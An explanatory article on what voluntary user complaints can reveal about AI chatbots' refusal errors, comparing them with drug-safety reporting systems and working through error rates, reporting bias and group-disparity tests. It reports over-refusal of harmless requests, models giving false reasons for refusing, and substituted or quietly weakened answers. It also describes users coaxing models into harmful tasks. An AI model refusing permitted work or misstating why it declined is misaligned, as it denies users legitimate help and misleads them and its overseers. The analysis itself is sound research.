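# What self-selected user complaints can and cannot reveal about an AI model's refusal errors

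## What are refusal errors, and what is a voluntary reporting system?

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want the models to refuse some requests, such as those for a nerve agent recipe or help breaking into a stranger's email. Harmless and harmful requests can look alike, so the models and the filters around them make mistakes in both directions. Over-refusal, which engineers call a false positive, is when a system declines or downgrades a request it should have served. Under-refusal, or a false negative, is when it answers a request it should have declined.

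A clear case of over-refusal came in June 2026, when a journalist typed "What is protein?" into Claude Fable 5, then a new model from Anthropic. The question triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. An example of under-refusal would be a chatbot that, when asked, writes a convincing text message to trick a grandparent into giving up a bank password.

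Nobody outside the AI companies sees all the requests users make, so the public learns about refusal errors largely from users who encounter them and choose to complain. Drug regulators have worked with voluntary complaints since the 1960s and have learned what conclusions those complaints can support.

A refusal is an error only relative to someone's policy about what the system should refuse. For example, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic still blocks questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design on that model because the answers could help someone build a weapon, although many of the people asking are legitimate scientists. A toxicologist whose question is blocked will call it a mistake, but the filter worked as Anthropic's policy intended. Anthropic also deliberately blocks some questions it considers very likely harmless, as a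 safety margin, and counts those blocks as false positives, so an over-refusal can be wrong about a particular question and still be what the developer intended.

National laws make the standards differ even more. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models to repeat Wikipedia articles word for word, an innocuous request. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek refused nearly 31% of the articles on topics that are sensitive in China. One can read many of those refusals as compliance with Chinese law, as Dai and colleagues point out, but a history class would find them harder to accept. The workable definition of a refusal error is therefore a decision that goes against the stated policy. A user who thinks the policy itself is too strict has a different complaint, which may be a good one but which counting errors can't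 settle.

### The forms a refusal takes

In the simplest case, the model itself declines, with a sentence that starts with something like "I'm sorry, but". Developers train models to do this. But the reason the model gives deserves little trust. Nearly 70% of the refusals that Dai and colleagues collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason. The model refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs, saying it was too long, yet it repeated a longer article in more than 380 cases.

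A refusal can also come from a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and can block them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers on the Fable models run on every request and on everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, leaving the user with little idea what to complain about.

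Customers can find it hard to tell whether the model or a classifier refused a request. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers, both kinds of refusal reach the customer's software under the same label, "refusal". Another field gives the classifier's category, such as cybersecurity or biology, but it is sometimes empty.

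The system may also pass a blocked request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Whether this is a refusal depends on the definition, since the user still gets an answer, often a good one. It belongs in the count because the user asked one model and got an answer from another. Anthropic's own apps display a notice when the switch happens. In software that other companies build on the model, later messages in a conversation that has fallen back can go straight to the weaker model without the marker for a switch. The data returned with each reply still include the name of the model that answered, but Bricken and colleagues warn that a developer who records only the model requested will get the count wrong.

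The hardest form of refusal to notice is a quietly weakened answer. *10th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the document Anthropic published with Fable 5, which describes safeguards against requests for help building competing advanced models. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The same model would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the user's prompt or adjust the model's internal workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it told Fortune (2026) that it would turn the hidden safeguards into visible fallbacks.

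Hidden non-compliance can occur without a special safeguard. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it returned a different one that described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes agreed to repeat an article and then stopped partway. Dai and colleagues counted only recognizable refusals in their refusal rates, which ranged from 1.2% of articles for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, and left out replies like these.

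### One system, three error rates

A refusal system has more than one error rate, although people quote a single "error rate". Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 990,000 are harmless and 10,000 are harmful under the developer's policy. It refuses 4,950 of the harmless requests and 9,000 of the harmful ones.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 4,950 | 985,050 | 990,000 |
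| Harmful requests | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| All requests | 13,950 | 986,050 | 1,000,000 |

This system refuses 4,950 of 990,000 harmless questions, or 0.5%, so someone who asks one is unlikely to be refused. A reviewer who looks only at the 13,950 refusals finds that 4,950 of them, or about 35%, are errors. A security officer cares instead about the 1,000 of 10,000 harmful requests, or 10%, that the system answers.

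All three figures are correct and describe the same system on the same day. They use different denominators, meaning the total number of cases in which problems were counted: 990,000 harmless requests, 13,950 refusals or 10,000 harmful requests. A company could truthfully advertise the 0.5% while a critic truthfully published the 35%.

The share of refusals that are errors also depends on how common harmful requests are, so it can change while the system stays the same. If only 1,000 of the million requests are harmful, the same filter, which stops 0.5% of harmless requests and 90% of harmful ones, refuses 4,995 harmless requests and 900 harmful ones. About 85% of its refusals are then errors. When harmful requests are this rare, even quite a good filter will refuse more harmless requests than harmful ones.

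Developers can trade these rates against each other. A stricter filter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Bricken and colleagues say Anthropic prioritized robustness when tuning its Fable 5 safeguards, accepting that they would sometimes block harmless technical work. Only a filter that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can improve both rates at once.

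Complaints come with none of these denominators. If 200 people report that the system wrongly refused them, the total number of wrongful refusals could be 300 or 300,000. Drug regulators have the same problem.

### How drug-safety reporting works

Companies test a medicine on volunteers before they sell it, but the trials are limited in size, length and the kinds of patient they include. A side effect that occurs in one person in 20,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000 people, but will appear later, when millions take the drug.

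From the late 1950s, doctors in dozens of countries gave the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women, often for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations, most visibly missing or shortened limbs, in about 10,000 children before manufacturers began to withdraw it in late 1961. Individual doctors had suspected the drug, but there was no central place to collect their reports. Governments then set up reporting systems to detect such patterns sooner.

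Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, and the World Health Organization's international programme followed in 1968. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains the programme's database, VigiBase, which now pools reports from national systems around the world. The European Union has EudraVigilance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) for drugs. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention jointly ran the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which dates from 1990.

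In March 2026 the US FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform that replaces FAERS and also displays VAERS reports. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year across seven databases. Reports now appear in real time instead of quarterly, and at the launch it was unclear how anyone would check their credibility at that speed, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*. Most of the research literature still refers to FAERS and VAERS.

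All these systems are built on spontaneous reports. *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* (Gavin, Sundermann and Wieland, 2025) defines a spontaneous report as an unsolicited communication about a suspected drug reaction, which a health professional, patient or other consumer sends to a regulator, a drug company or a similar body. Unsolicited means that nobody went looking for the case. A friend or relative of the patient may also report. The reporter needs no proof, and the European Medicines Agency, in *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), urges people to report even when it is unclear whether the medicine caused the side effect.

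Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* explains that consumers and health professionals voluntarily send some of the reports in the FAERS data directly to the FDA, while manufacturers submit others. A company that hears of a reaction that is both serious and missing from the drug's label must send an expedited report, and the international standard allows it 15 calendar days. Reporting is therefore voluntary for the person who first describes the reaction, but a company that receives the report may be legally required to pass it on.

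FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), the American edition of that international standard, requires only four things for a valid report: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspect product, and at least one suspected reaction or other noteworthy observation, such as a drug that failed to work. If any of these is missing, the company should try to find it before submitting the case. The standard distinguishes an adverse event, which is anything bad that happens to a patient after taking a drug, from an adverse reaction, which someone suspects the drug caused. A spontaneous report counts as a suspected reaction even if the reporter gives no view on the cause. The requirements are deliberately minimal because a regulator that demanded proof from each reporter would learn about problems too late.

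The regulator files each report under standard medical terms, so that reports of "liver failure" and "hepatic failure" end up together. A patient and a physician may both report the same case, so somebody has to spot the duplicate. The regulator then looks for patterns. Suppose eleven doctors in different towns each report a patient whose liver failed within a month of starting the same new antibiotic. No single report proves much, because livers fail for many reasons, but eleven together might be a signal.

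In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) give the accepted definition of a signal, which is information that suggests a new and possibly causal link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is likely enough to be true to justify checking. Statistics can identify candidates by finding drugs and reactions that are reported together more often than the rest of the database would predict, but clinicians still have to read the reports. Cutroneo and colleagues insist on distinguishing signals from risk, which is the probability that a harm will occur combined with its severity. Estimating risk requires knowing how many people took the drug and how many of them fell ill, and spontaneous reports provide neither number.

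### How far the comparison with drugs goes

A complaint about a refusal has much the same structure as a drug report. It involves a product (here, a particular model with particular filters on a particular date), a suspected problem, and a person who volunteered to describe it. Nobody reading the complaint knows how many other people made similar requests without trouble. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, recommended adverse event reporting for AI and cited the vaccine system as one precedent. It focused on more serious harms than refusals, chiefly damage to life, property or finances. A wrongly refused question rarely injures anyone and is more like a drug that failed to work, which is also a reason to report under the medical standard.

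A drug regulator struggles to establish whether the product caused a reported event, because the patient was already ill and may have been taking other medicines. With an open refusal, it is clear that the system refused, and the dispute is over whether it should have. The cause is uncertain only when the system quietly gives a weakened answer, because the user cannot tell whether a safeguard weakened it or the model simply did poorly.

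The comparison is limited mainly because a refusal happens on a company's computers and can leave a log, whereas a drug reaction often happens at home, weeks after the first dose, and goes unrecorded unless someone reports it. If classifiers check every request, as they do on the Fable models, the company can count the requests and the blocks, so its records may contain the denominator that outsiders lack. But the log can show that a classifier flagged a request without showing whether it was right to, and a harmful request that the classifier missed will look like any other answered request.

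Investigators can also reproduce a refusal far more easily than a drug reaction. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the Wikipedia article "Anti-abortion movements" 100 times, the model refused it 75 times. A user who reports a refusal of that article and another who can't reproduce it could therefore both be right.

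## Who reports a problem, and who stays silent?

A wrongful refusal becomes a complaint only if the user notices it, believes it was wrong, cares enough to complain and knows where to do so. People drop out at each of these steps, and some kinds of people drop out far more than others.

The reporting probability is the chance that someone who encounters a problem reports it. It is the product of the chances at each step after the refusal. Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 800 notice the refusal, 400 think it was a mistake, 80 care enough to act, 20 know where to complain and 10 finish the complaint. The reporting probability is then 1%.

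Suppose a chatbot wrongly refuses 1,000 people and 1% of them complain. If that rate were the same for everyone, the 10 complaints would be a small but fair sample of the refusals. But suppose 5% of software developers complain and only 0.1% of retired people do. If the chatbot wrongly refuses 1,000 people in each group, the developers send 50 complaints and the retired people send one. Someone reading those 51 complaints would probably conclude that the filter has a problem with programming questions.

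### How much goes unreported

Researchers measure how many drug reactions go unreported by searching intensively for reactions, for instance in one hospital, and then checking how many of them also reached the reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Across that range, the number of reactions that reach the database falls from 18 in every 100 to 2, so reporting can be nine times as complete in one place as in another.

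Serious reactions are reported somewhat more often, but not consistently. In general practice, Hazell and Shakir found a median of 95% unreported for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, the figure for serious reactions was 95%. Even very noticeable reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a life-threatening drug reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, yet only 4% of 674 episodes in Canada over six years reached the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review describes an Australian centre that filed reports for 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so local habits seem to matter a great deal.

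*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still cites estimates that only 6% to 10% of reactions are reported.

### Meeting the refusal and noticing it

People can complain only about refusals they encounter, and some users encounter more than others. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined chat logs from LMSYS, collected on a website for comparing models, and WildChat, collected from a free service whose users agreed to share their conversations. About 2.5% of the answers in LMSYS were refusals, compared with less than 1% in WildChat. People who like to test models therefore encounter more refusals than people who use them for everyday tasks.

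Drug reports have the same ambiguity. Adopo, Daynes and colleagues (2022), in *Patient involvement in pharmacovigilance*, compared 67,526 reports from patients with 371,653 from health professionals, filed in France between 2011 and 2020. Women accounted for 79% of the cases reported by patients and 55% of those reported by professionals. Women may be more willing to report, but they may also have more reactions, and they use more health care. About half of the patient reports concerned levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that women take far more often than men and that received heavy news coverage in France in 2017.

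Surveys of intentions even suggest the opposite. Of the 13 patient studies reviewed in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023), two found that men were more inclined to report. Separating exposure from willingness to report would require estimates of under-reporting for each group. Germany has no current estimates for women, men, particular age groups or types of reporter, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*.

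Users must also notice a problem before they can report it. An open refusal is hard to miss, but a user can easily overlook a fallback or a quietly weakened answer. Refusals can also go unnoticed when an agent, a program that works through a long task by calling a model repeatedly, runs with no user watching. If the model refuses one of those calls, the agent may try again, skip the step or hand in a poorer result, and the person who receives the result may never learn why. Patients can similarly fail to recognise a reaction to a medicine. In *Barriers and enablers of adverse drug event reporting in South Africa* (Ncube, Lubbe and colleagues, 2025), 17 of 58 lay people who had not reported a bad reaction agreed that they had not realised at the time that the medicine was involved. Complaints will therefore lean towards refusals that are easy to notice.

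### Resenting the refusal

The largest body of evidence on how people react to refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, the website behind the LMSYS logs. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or calls a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt and one answer per model.

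Pasch sorted answers into five categories covering ethical refusals, technical refusals, disclaimers and ordinary answers. In an ethical refusal, the model cites safety, law or decency, while in a technical refusal it cites a limitation, such as having no access to live data. In a disclaimer, the model expresses a reservation but still attempts the task. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, drawn from contests where a phrase such as "I'm sorry" suggested a refusal, and used them to train a small language model to label the rest. The small model matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back from training.

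| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Voters disliked both kinds of refusal, but they disliked ethical refusals much more. Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal cut the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal cut it by 21, after adjusting for the competing models, answer length and how closely the answers matched the prompt. Longer ethical refusals did better than short ones.

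People resent a refusal less when they attribute it to a technical limit, and this difference could distort complaints. A user who believes GPT-4.1's usual explanation, that an article is too long to repeat, may therefore be less likely to complain.

Arena voters, like complainants, chose to take part. They sought out a site for comparing models, and Pasch warns that they may not represent users in general. Liu and colleagues note that the prompts there include more edge cases and ill-defined tasks than those in WildChat, so some voters were probably trying to provoke a refusal. Voters also have more reason to resent a refusal than ordinary users do, because the second answer often shows them that the task was possible. But the site asks for a vote after every contest, so voters don't have to find a reporting channel or make a special effort to use it. Their votes are therefore better evidence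 of how much people resent refusals than of how many would report one.

They also don't show that the refusals were wrong. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, an automated check for harmful text, and it flagged only 30% of them. The other 70% included requests for light-hearted jokes and for help with cheating in video games. That suggests a good deal of over-refusal, but the tool checks for a fixed list of harms and doesn't apply the policy of each model that refused. Voters were only a little more forgiving when the tool had flagged the prompt. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of their contests and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%.

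In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people requests to put to a chatbot, each with an assigned motive. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people with. Participants preferred full answers, and their assigned motive made almost no difference to how they judged the reply. People who really have bad motives may react differently. Still, if justified and mistaken refusals annoy users about equally, their annoyance is a poor guide to which refusals were mistakes.

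The wording of a refusal matters more. In the same experiment, a vague partial answer with no explicit refusal drew less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. A developer could therefore reduce complaints by making refusals vaguer, without correcting any errors.

Explaining a refusal can also make users less dissatisfied with it, though not always. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people in the United States each rate 18 responses, a mix of true answers, false answers and refusals. The refusals were for lack of knowledge, not for safety. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 on a five-point satisfaction scale. Adding a reason raised that to 1.9 when two of the 18 responses were refusals, but made no clear difference when four were. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated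 the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

Participants in both experiments came from Prolific, an online panel of people paid to take part in studies. Neither experiment included a survey asking a representative sample of AI users how often a model had refused them or what they did next, though that would be the most useful survey to have.

### Caring enough to act

Evidence on drug reactions suggests that people tend not to report mild problems. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions* compares two ways of finding reactions to cancer drugs in Chinese hospital care. Active monitoring, where staff look for reactions, found 160, while spontaneous reporting produced 50 over the same period. Active monitoring found 95 mild reactions and 20 severe ones, and spontaneous reporting found 15 of each. If both methods were picking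 up the same cases, voluntary reports caught most of the severe reactions but few of the mild ones. Severe reactions made up 12.5% of what staff found and 30% of what people reported. The numbers are small, but someone who had only the reports would think reactions to the drugs were much more severe than they were.

For the first six months after a new drug goes on sale in Japan, company representatives visit hospitals and clinics every two to four weeks and ask about adverse reactions. Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, followed 5,967 reported reactions to five drugs from one manufacturer over their first two years on sale. After the visits ended, the ratio of serious to non-serious reported reactions rose for all five drugs. Doctors probably report minor reactions when asked and otherwise report mainly serious ones.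 But the study had no drug without visits for comparison, and the kinds of patients taking each drug may also have changed.

Matsuda and colleagues also expected doctors to lose interest in reactions that were already well known or common. They found no clear pattern for reactions listed prominently in the drug's official leaflet, but common reactions made up a steadily smaller share of reports for two of the five drugs. This is fairly weak support for the idea that people stop reporting problems once they are familiar with them.

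The tilt towards severe cases also depends on who is reporting. In the French data, 63% of professionals' reports described serious reactions (roughly, those that led to death, hospitalisation or lasting disability), compared with 26% of patients' reports. The patients were also younger, with a median age of 50 against 61 in the professionals' reports, but Adopo and colleagues found that this difference disappeared once they adjusted for seriousness. Older people's reactions more often put them in hospital, where a doctor may file the report. A complaint system open only to business customers and one open to everybody would probably differ in the same way, giving different pictures of the same model.

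Most wrongful refusals are a minor inconvenience to the user, who can ask again in different words. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found that 30 of the users' 34 second messages contained some feedback on the first answer. Their definition of feedback is broad and includes rephrasing the request, correcting the model or asking for more detail. Users fix many failures this way without reporting them outside the conversation.

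Liu and colleagues checked samples of 1,000 turns from the same logs and found that refusals were no more common just before a user sent negative feedback than elsewhere. If people resented refusals as much as Arena voters do, refusals should have been especially common there. The researchers concluded that users mostly react to poor answers and not to refusals.

That may be right, but there are other explanations. In one test, the software that picked out the feedback correctly classified only 55% of messages as positive, negative or neither. More importantly, the method can detect displeasure only if the user types another message, so it misses people who read a refusal and close the window.

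### Finding a channel and using it

Even people with a serious problem may not know where to report it. Of the 203 respondents in the South African survey who had suffered a bad reaction, 120 (59%) had reported it. That is far higher than the 6% implied by Hazell and Shakir's median, but about four in five had told their doctor, who may or may not have passed it on. Of the lay people who had told nobody, 78% said they did not know where to report. Ncube and colleagues recruited their respondents through a link in a news article, and 86% had been to university or college, so the general public is probably even less well informed.

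Larger reviews give a similar picture. In 1976, Inman listed reasons why doctors fail to report, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon and colleagues used an extended version to sort the findings of 65 studies of health professionals. Ignorance about what to report, or how, appeared in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which includes both lack of time and putting things off, appeared in 85%. In the studies that mentioned these reasons, roughly a third of respondents on average gave each one. Age, sex and years of experience seemed to matter little.

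For patients, background seems to matter more. Costa and colleagues found three studies linking education to reporting, and in all three, better-educated people were more likely to report. The studies disagreed about age. In France, Adopo and colleagues found fewer patient reports per head in regions with more manual workers, though a comparison of regions can't show which individuals stayed silent.

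Chatbots usually have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but people rarely use them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers pressed a button on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in about 2% of conversations. An AI model rated the tone of what they typed as negative in about 7% of turns and positive in 1%. Its ratings agreed with human judges only three times in four, but displeasure was still much more common than button presses.

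*Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites another count, in which just under 4% of about 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, much of it as brief as "wrong". Satisfied users give feedback even less often, because they tend to end the conversation once they have what they want. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback accounts for 1.25% of user messages. None of these figures is specific to refusals, so they indicate how rarely people give feedback of any kind. But in a trial with 20 people, Sharma and colleagues got more frequent and more useful feedback by building prompts and aids for it into the chat window.

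Writing a public complaint takes more effort than pressing a feedback button. On OpenAI's developer forum, users keep an *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, which holds a handful of cases. In one, ChatGPT refused to name the figure in a famous religious artwork because it would not identify "real people". In another, a developer fixing his own app's login system needed an access token, a kind of temporary key. ChatGPT repeatedly declined to help him make one, so he switched to a rival tool, which did it quickly. He then described the episode in detail. A developer who had the same experience but didn't write about it would have left no record.

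### Who is likely to be missing, and who over-represented

Some of these gaps have data behind them, and others rest only on reasoning.

| Group | Likely place in the complaints | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who rephrase and move on | Missing | Partly measured: Liu and colleagues saw the rephrasing, but not whether these users also complained |
| People who leave | Missing | Partly measured: Nam and colleagues linked a negative tone to leaving, but not to refusals |
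| People embarrassed by the topic | Missing | Plausible |
| Speakers of less-served languages | Missing | Plausible |
| Automated agents with no user watching | Missing | Plausible |
| Developers | Over-represented | Plausible, with individual cases |
| Paying users | Over-represented | Plausible |
| People with large followings | Over-represented | Plausible, with individual cases |
| People who want the filter loosened for harmful ends | Over-represented | Partly measured: some praise models for complying, but nobody has counted their complaints |

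The evidence on people who leave is weak. Nam and colleagues found that developers who had sounded more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15). The sample included only people with more than ten requests, so it excluded anyone who gave up after trying the assistant a few times.

Of the studies that García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed, 45% mention medical professionals who hold back from reporting because they lack confidence or fear looking ridiculous, a partial parallel to embarrassment among AI users. A person whose question about sex or addiction was refused has a stronger reason to keep quiet, since complaining means showing the question to a stranger. In the Arena, where voting doesn't expose the user, refusals of prompts flagged as sexual won only 5% of their contests. The sample is just 42, but it suggests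 that people do resent such refusals when they can object without exposing themselves.

Speakers of languages for which developers provide less training data and support may find that the complaint form and the forum are both in English. The experiments provide little evidence about these users because Nahar and colleagues recruited only fluent English speakers.

Paying users may not be more likely to complain, even though they have lost something they paid for. In the South African survey, only 5 of the 117 people who explained why they had reported a reaction wanted a refund, while 108 wanted to keep others safe. A large following may not make a person more likely to complain either, but it lets one complaint reach thousands of people, as when a journalist published Fable 5's response to "What is protein?".

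People who want the filter loosened for harmful purposes are the hardest to account for. Liu and colleagues found that prompts which drew praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users thanked models for answering requests the models should have declined. In LMSYS, some users praised a model to coax it further into harmful tasks. Such users have a strong reason to complain when a filter stops them, and posing as a frustrated researcher would make their complaint more convincing.

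## Can the number of complaints be turned into an error rate?

The number of complaints about a chatbot depends on how many requests people make, how often the chatbot refuses them and how readily they complain. These combine as follows:

complaints = requests × (share wrongly refused × chance that the user reports it + share rightly refused × chance that the user reports it)

The share wrongly refused is the over-refusal rate, measured here as a fraction of all requests, not just harmless ones. The chance next to it is the reporting probability for those errors. The rest of the equation covers refusals that followed the developer's policy but still drew a complaint, perhaps from a toxicologist who thinks the policy is too strict or from someone with harmful plans. The equation assumes that nobody complains twice about the same refusal or invents one, so someone has to remove duplicate and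 made-up complaints first.

### One count and four unknowns

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests and 500 complaints. Usually only the developer knows the number of requests, and even the developer may not know the other four quantities. Very different values fit the same count:

| Wrongful refusals | Share of them that users report | Rightful refusals | Share of them that users report | Complaints |
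|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 0% | 500 |
| 50,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 0% | 500 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 0% | 500 |
| 0 | – | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 |

In the last row, the filter has made no mistakes. A reviewer could detect this by reading the complaints, because every one would concern a refusal that followed the policy. But reading them can't distinguish the other three rows, where all 500 complaints are genuine and the number of errors varies a hundredfold.

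The number of complaints can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose Model A and Model B each receive 10 million requests, and users report only wrongful refusals. Model A wrongly refuses 0.5% of requests, which makes 50,000 errors, and users report 1% of them, so it receives 500 complaints. Model B wrongly refuses 0.1%, which makes 10,000 errors, and users report 8% of them. It therefore receives 800 complaints, 60% more than Model A, despite making a fifth as many errors.

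An eightfold difference in reporting is plausible, since studies of drug reactions found differences about that large between settings. Model B might show a notice with a complaint button at every fallback, while Model A gives vague answers that users don't recognise as refusals. Ranking the two by complaints would then favour Model A because its refusals are harder to notice.

Dividing the number of complaints by the share of wrongful refusals that people report would give the total number of wrongful refusals, but calculating that share requires already knowing the total. The rate at which Nam and colleagues saw developers press feedback buttons can't be used instead, because it is a share of all answers, good and bad.

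Comparing a model with itself over time needs a weaker assumption. If the reporting probability stays the same and rightful refusals draw few complaints, complaints per request rise and fall in proportion to the error rate, even if the reporting probability is unknown. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) also rely on the reporting probability cancelling out in comparisons. They note that a raw count of AI incidents mixes people's willingness to report, the amount of use and the harm per use, and they estimate use and harm separately.

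Their worked example is chatbot conversations in which people in the United States seek support about suicide or self-harm. A conversation counts as a failure if the chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. They estimated that failures rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while these conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that failed fell from 60% to a third. The estimates are rough because they took figures that OpenAI published for its own models, on conversations it described as challenging, and applied them to every such conversation on every platform. But the number of failures has to be divided by use whether or not those figures are accurate.

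The assumption of steady reporting can easily fail for refusals. A US government order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for more than two weeks in 2026. When Anthropic brought the model back on 1 July, it added a new safety classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A rise in programmers' complaints that month would fit the warning, but the interruption may also have changed who was using the model and how ready they were to complain.

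A developer can measure some changes without complaints. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks on Fable 5 by about 85% in its own testing. This figure doesn't measure how much the error rate fell, because fallbacks also include requests that Anthropic intends to block.

### Comparing groups of users

With some assumptions about reporting, complaints can show that a system fails one group more often than others, even when the overall error rate is unknown. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) worked out which assumptions are needed.

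They imagine an incident database that collects individuals' reports about one system, such as a vaccine or a bank's loan algorithm. (The best-known AI incident databases instead collect news stories about any AI system.) Reports arrive one at a time, each with enough detail to place the reporter in one or more groups, such as women, people over 65, or women over 65. The people running the database don't know how many members of each group the system harmed, but they do know each group's share of the reference population, meaning everyone who used the system and could have reported.

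The test checks whether a group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the reference population, where β is a chosen factor. Suppose Portuguese speakers make 10% of the requests to a chatbot and β is 1.75. The test flags them once there is good evidence that they send more than 17.5% of the complaints.

The administrators want to check after every report to catch problems early. With an ordinary statistical test, this causes false alarms, because anyone who checks often enough will eventually find a striking pattern that arose by chance. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the administrators check. One type counts each group's reports and raises an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a margin that allows for chance and repeated checking.

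Another type of test works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly at the threshold. If the true share is at or below the threshold, the gambler can't expect to make money. The chance of ever turning £1 into £10 is then at most one in ten, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. With 29 groups, any of 29 gamblers could get lucky, so the test flags a group only when its gambler reaches £290. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

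### From reports to harm

Such a test shows only that a group files more than its share of reports. To connect reports with harm, Dai, Gradu and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio as the rate at which a group files reports divided by the rate at which it suffers harm. A group with 200 wrongful refusals and 10 complaints has a ratio of 0.05. Mistaken complaints also count, so the ratio can be higher than the probability that a wrongful refusal is reported, and it can exceed 1.

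Their first proposition concerns relative risk, a group's rate of harm divided by the population's average rate. If a group is over-represented among reports by a factor of at least β, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then its relative risk is at least β/b.

By Bayes' rule, a group with 10% of the requests and 17.5% of the complaints files 1.75 times as many complaints per request as the average. Complaints per request equal errors per request multiplied by complaints per error. The factor of 1.75 is therefore the group's relative risk (its errors per request divided by the average) multiplied by its relative report-to-incidence ratio (its complaints per error divided by the average). If no group's complaints per error are more than 25% above the average, this group's relative risk is at least 1.75 divided by 1.25, or 1.4, which means the system fails it at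 least 40% more often than average.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 25% limit. In the earlier example, the chatbot wrongly refused as many retired people as software developers, but the developers sent 50 of the 51 complaints. If the two groups make equally many requests, developers are over-represented in the complaints by a factor of 1.96. Someone who assumed the 25% limit would conclude that the chatbot wrongly refuses developers at least 57% more often than average, when it wrongly refuses both groups equally often.

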